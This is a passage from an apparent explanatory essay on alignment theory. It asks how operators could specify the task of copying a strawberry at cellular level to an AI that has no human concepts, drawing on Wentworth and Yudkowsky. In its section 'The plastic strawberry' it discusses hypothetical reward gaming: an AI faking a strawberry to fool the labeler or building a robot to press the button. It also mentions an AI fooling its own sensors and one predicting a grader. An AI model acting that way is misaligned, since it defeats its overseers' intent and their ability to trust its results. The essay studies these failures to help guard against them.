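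If a model predicted well but contained neither variable, the result would be hard to interpret, because the category might be less natural than it seems, or the model might have had enough memory to follow every molecule without a summary. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by training smaller and smaller models on the same data and checking whether the compartments appear before the predictions fail.

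## Giving the task to an AI that has no human categories

Suppose researchers trained a model on undivided physical data and found that it had a variable for cells and even one close to "strawberry". Its operators would still have to turn an English order into something the AI could act on, without teaching it English or telling it about people. For most of the words, they could use coordinates, a physical definition or a sample. If they could put a real strawberry in front of the AI, it might not need the category "strawberry".

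### The order, word by word

| Word | Coordinates | Physical definition | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | Yes, one object in each of two regions | Yes, given a rule for where one object ends | Not needed |
| Strawberries | Only for a fruit that already exists | Partly, by genome, organ and ripeness | Yes, one fruit or several |
| Identical | No | Yes, as a tolerance for each property | Hardly, since no matching pair exists |
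| Cellular level | No | Mostly, with doubtful cases to settle | Yes, tissue with the cells outlined |
| Plate | Yes | Poorly, because use defines it | Yes, but a location is enough |

The operators can replace the word "plate" with a position, because they want the strawberries in one particular place. "Plate" seems to be the most human word in the order. People call a disc of china or a square of slate a plate when they serve food on it, but they call the same disc an ornament when it hangs on a wall.

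That position has to be defined relative to something, because the Earth moves around the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second and would immediately leave a fixed point in space behind. *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger* (Yudkowsky, 2016) uses a simpler task, a strawberry on the pedestal in front of the AI's webcam, which defines the position relative to the AI's own equipment. If someone might move the plate, the operators could attach a radio beacon to it and measure the position from the beacon.

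Nobody can teach "identical" with examples, because nobody has ever had two strawberries that match cell for cell. The closest thing in nature may be a pair of roundworms. Adult hermaphrodites of *Caenorhabditis elegans* nearly all have the same 959 nuclei in their body cells, in almost the same arrangement. The operators could use two worms to show the AI what kind of match they want, but they would still have to state how far a cell in a strawberry may stray.

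Coordinates might also help to limit side effects. In an online discussion, one participant suggested getting an AI to think only about a particular volume of five cubic feet, or only about structures smaller than 10 micrometres. Another replied that a machine working intensely inside a small cube and ignoring everything outside it could still give off a dangerous amount of heat. The size limit also wouldn't suit the strawberry task, since a typical strawberry flesh cell is about 180 micrometres wide.

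### Name it, define it or show one

A human-blind AI has no words, so to name the kind, its operators would have to find the right variable inside the AI and point to it. A low-level physical model may have no such variable, but in *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth is encouraged that researchers can find simple internal markers for concepts like "tree" in neural networks trained only to predict. If an AI had such a marker for strawberries, the operators could use it as a name, but they would still have to check whether it covered one variety or the whole genus, and whether it included hard green fruit.

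The operators could try a physical definition instead. In *Pointing to a Flower*, Wentworth considers how to pick out a single flower in a physical model, given a boundary around it. One candidate definition uses the DNA sequence typical of the material inside the boundary. The flower is then whatever lies inside fatty membranes that contain nearly the same DNA, plus anything within a few micrometres of those membranes.

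Wentworth rejects this definition. Microscopists can swell a flower to see it better, which bursts its cells, but he still considers it the same flower. The definition also fails for clones, which matters more here, because it would include the leaves and roots, as well as the fruit, of every plant of a strawberry variety. The operators could add conditions about the organ, its ripeness and the edges of a single fruit, but they would have to think of every wrong object in advance.

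The operators can avoid most of this by presenting one strawberry and asking for a copy. Suppose they set a strawberry on a stand in a sealed chamber and mark out a box that contains only the fruit and some air. Two opposite corners define the box, so they need six coordinates. In a space 10 centimetres wide, specifying each coordinate to the nearest 0.1 millimetres takes about 10 bits, so the box takes about 60 bits.

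The AI then records what is in the box, keeps only the properties that the sameness standard covers, and builds an object elsewhere whose record matches. For an 11.5-gram fruit, a list of cell types and positions came to about 73 million bits, and the AI gets all of them from the fruit. If the scan destroys the original, the AI can build two copies from the record. It never needs to know what kind of thing it is copying, and it could copy a mushroom the same way.

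The operators still have to mark out the object by deciding whether to include the stalk, any drops of water and the bacteria on the skin, which are cells too. A reader of *Pointing to a Flower* objected that a petal is also an object, so a program can't determine which of the two somebody means. This is a problem for a program that has to work out where an object ends or follow it as it grows. It matters much less when the task is to make a copy, because the AI copies whatever is in the box.

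The sameness standard has to be more detailed. If it covered only the number and position of cells, an object made of 1.96 million plastic compartments would meet it. Adding cell types would exclude the plastic, but the order lets the molecules differ, so the AI could match every cell and still leave a poison in the juice. A 1% limit on chemical differences wouldn't be enough, since 1% of the fruit is 115 milligrams and some toxins kill in far smaller doses. The operators would have to forbid new substances or list the properties that make the fruit safe to eat. The AI would then no longer need the category "strawberry", but the standard would include some of the human interest behind the word.

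Neither Yudkowsky's nor Soares's statement of the task gives the AI an original strawberry to copy, although Soares speaks of duplicating one when he explains the task. Adding an original makes the engineering harder, because the AI can no longer choose a small, regular fruit and has to reproduce every irregularity in the fruit it is given. But nobody then has to define a strawberry, and because the operators no longer use the word, it doesn't matter that a replica fails the Alignment Research Center's definition.

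A person still chose which object to put in the box, but that choice tells the AI almost nothing about how people think.

### The plastic strawberry

If the operators don't want to supply an original, they can show the AI many strawberries and let it work out what they have in common. Yudkowsky explains why this can fail however many they show. One person, Finn, puts objects on a pedestal in front of the AI's camera, and another, Greta, presses a button whenever she sees a strawberry there. After training, the AI itself has to put a strawberry on the pedestal.

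The AI might make a plastic strawberry good enough to fool Greta, or build a small robot to press the button. Both would count as successes by the labels. A chain of causes connects the strawberry farm to the button, including the fruit, Finn's hands, Greta's eyes, her judgement and her finger. The operators mean the fruit, but "things from strawberry farms", "things that make Greta think of strawberries" and "anything that gets the button pressed" also separate the examples well.

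Extra examples can make the AI more likely to learn the wrong concept, because concepts causally closer to the button fit the labels better. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, the button-presser slips on a banana peel and labels a scarf as a strawberry. That label fits the concept "the button went down" but not the concept "strawberry".

Suppose Greta labels 1,000 objects as "strawberry" or "not strawberry" and gets 1% of them wrong. Someone who knows which objects are strawberries, and how often she errs, still has about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about each label, or 81 bits in all. An AI that chooses the shortest overall description of its data would switch to a rival concept that predicted all her mistakes if it took fewer than 81 extra bits to state. If the AI already has a detailed model of Greta, the rival would take few extra bits.

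A human-blind AI has no such model, and building one to explain ten mistakes would take far more than 81 bits. So it is much less likely to settle on "things that make Greta think of strawberries". But it could still settle on "the button went down", which takes only mechanics to describe.

The AI can't settle the matter by experiment either. If it puts a plastic fruit on the pedestal, Greta presses the button, which supports the wrong concept. If it presses the button itself while the pedestal is empty, that supports an even worse one. Yudkowsky therefore suggests that the AI describe the rival concepts to its operators and ask which they meant, but this is difficult for an AI with no language. He also considers an AI that stays as close as possible to the successful examples, for instance by getting the same brand of strawberry from the same supermarket, but the strawberry task has no successful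 examples.

He also suggests forbidding explanations that pass through Greta or the button. But a clever learner might then attribute to the fruit very complicated properties that amount to a hidden model of Greta. He thinks limiting the complexity of the strawberry concept might prevent this, and he doesn't regard the problem as hopeless.

The request for a copy needs no labels, so there is no button to press. The AI compares the contents of two regions in its own physical model. Its operators must still make sure that its goal concerns the regions and not the camera's view of them. In *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, Yudkowsky (2016) proposes a test of whether a learning algorithm can distinguish the two. Researchers would give the algorithm the means to fool its own sensors and check whether it still pursued the real object. A test like this would suit a machine that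 copies fruit, because testing could start with simple objects whose copies people can check.

### How far would its concepts resemble ours?

Wentworth and Yudkowsky disagree about how often an AI would have a concept that operators could point to. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth guesses that their main difference is that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis. Two years earlier, Yudkowsky wrote that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right about this at 10 to 20%, and says that if he is, a 99% chance of disaster would be a reasonable estimate.

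Yudkowsky's answer in the comments was milder than his earlier statement. He expected the AI's concepts to overlap somewhat with human ones that serve purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if it had distinct thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap for concepts about what one can do with things, and the least for what he calls reflective concepts, whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, since it depends on who is trying to understand. He also put human values and corrigibility in this group.

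Someone in the same discussion listed "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that aren't reflective. Another participant disputed "marriage", because a priest and a court can disagree about whether the same two people were ever married. No one raised that objection to "apple", and "strawberry" is presumably not reflective either, at least for the plants that exist today. "Plate" is a concept about use, so on Yudkowsky's view operators have a reason to replace it with a position. Stopping after the task is a much more reflective concept.

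Wentworth replied about a year and a half later. He thought it obvious that an AI wouldn't apply "easy to understand" to itself as a person does. It might still have the concept "easy for a human to understand", because that would help it predict people, but he wasn't confident of this. He considered the question less important than Yudkowsky did. The first things he would want from a strong AI look like hard science and engineering, and he usually doesn't imagine giving it instructions in ordinary language. He also suggested that corrigibility may have a simple description that doesn't depend on the AI's own mind, even if Yudkowsky reaches it by asking how an AI would want its own creations to behave.

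A human-blind AI isn't supposed to predict people, so the point about predicting them doesn't apply to it, but the point about science and engineering does. The two men are fairly close on that second point. If Yudkowsky allows an AI to think about electrons, he has little reason not to let it think about membranes and nuclei, since it needs to do so for the same kind of prediction.

### How rough can the pointer be?

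Even if the AI has the right concept, the operators may not be able to point to it exactly. Wentworth thinks they won't have to, because natural abstractions form a nearly discrete set, in which no abstraction has others arbitrarily close to it. If so, a pointer that lands near a concept identifies it, just as a badly aimed finger can still pick out one of three trees in a field.

He claims that two people who have an ordinary notion of snow won't have slightly different notions of it. People can also divide snow into finer kinds, but he expects each of those to be unambiguous too. He doesn't claim that every mind uses every concept. A prehistoric tribe on an island near the equator, for example, would probably never form the concept of snow.

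His main evidence is that people learn words from a few examples. Suppose a listener has a million possible meanings in mind and each well-chosen example eliminates half of those that remain. Twenty examples are then enough, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. If the word could refer to any subset of 1,000 objects, there would be 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible meanings, and labels for 999 of the objects would not determine whether the word applies to the last one.

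The nested groups of strawberry plants show how this might work. A single Red Rhapsody fruit is an equally good example of the variety, the hybrid species, the genus or the rose family. A second example from another variety rules out Red Rhapsody, and a third, a pale yellow wild strawberry, rules out the hybrid species. A mock strawberry, marked as a wrong answer, rules out the family. These four samples pick out the genus, as long as the AI considers only these four groups. A leaf and a green fruit, both marked wrong, would help it narrow the category to ripe fruit.

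These plants plausibly form discrete categories because evolution left gaps between them. Ripeness and the finer cell types are less likely to, since they vary continuously. Strawberries that the AI designs may not either, because the AI could fill the gaps. A rough pointer is therefore safest when the operators want something like what already exists, but this task asks for an object that nobody has made before.

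Wentworth also notes that people can refer to a summary without being able to hold it in their heads. For example, they could refer to a tree's genome before anyone could read DNA. Similarly, the operators can refer to the 73 million bits in the box without knowing any of them.

### An AI that simulates quantum fields

Wentworth uses a thought experiment to show how an AI could be very capable without ever using a human concept. The AI models the whole world directly as quantum fields. People and strawberries are somewhere in the model, because the fields include them, but the AI never reasons in terms of either. To give it an instruction, somebody would have to write it in terms of fields.

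One reader of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* doubted that this would be a problem. The reader argued that physicists can still answer school mechanics questions without using relativity, so such an AI could presumably use human concepts when it needed to. Wentworth asked why it would bother. The AI could simulate the effects of each sound its loudspeaker might make and choose the sound with the best result. In an exam, it could predict which answer the grader would mark correct without considering what the question meant.

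The reader then asked why the AI's concepts matter if it acts just as well without ours. Wentworth answered that "just as well" means just as well at achieving the goal as the AI understands it. If people tell the AI to improve a company in a way they would accept, its concepts of "company" and "accept" may differ from theirs in unfamiliar situations.

Another participant proposed that the AI simulate a wise philosopher and report the philosopher's opinions. A critic replied that training can't guarantee this. The AI might instead have learned to predict the sound waves in one part of the philosopher's room, or the contents of a computer's memory, and these would match the opinions only while the philosopher was there. The participant thought this problem came from the AI knowing too much rather than from alien concepts, and that a company would notice the errors and fix them. The critic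 was worried about situations where nobody is present to notice.

Wentworth said that he didn't expect a strong AI to work like this and was partly playing devil's advocate. The storage required is a reason to agree with him, since the full microstate of one strawberry would fill more than 600 million petabytes. An AI with any realistic amount of memory has to summarise, and the theorems on natural latents give some reason to expect summaries that people could recognise.

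The thought experiment also doesn't fit a human-blind AI well. A simulation of the whole world would contain people, so the builders would have to limit the simulation to something like the sealed chamber. The AI then couldn't consult a simulated philosopher, and its operators would have to give the order in physical terms.

An AI without the concept "strawberry" could probably represent the request to copy. Quantum fields have positions, so the 60 bits that describe the box still describe it. The sameness standard would be much harder to write, because the operators would need a procedure that starts from the fields and finds membranes, walls and nuclei. That procedure would involve a lot of physics and biology, but no psychology.

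### Getting the AI to pursue it

Yudkowsky suspects that his larger disagreement with others is about training. Even if the intended goal has a fairly short translation into the AI's concepts, he doubts that current training methods can reliably make an AI pursue that goal, or any other that its builders choose. Wentworth shares this doubt, but hopes that researchers will learn to find the part of an AI that searches for plans and give it a new target.

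Another critic thinks training is especially unlikely to instil the goal "duplicate a strawberry". The critic argues that it would be very hard to raise a person who cared about little else, even with a deep understanding of human motivation, and that it should be similarly hard to instil such a narrow goal in a mind that develops through reward. The comparison may not hold for a system designed so that its goal can be replaced, but nobody has yet built a very capable system of that kind.

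A physical specification would at least give Wentworth's method a clear target, because the operators could write the comparison between the two regions as a program and test it on ordinary objects first. They would still need to find where the AI keeps its goal and make sure that it used their program and not an approximation it had learned in training.
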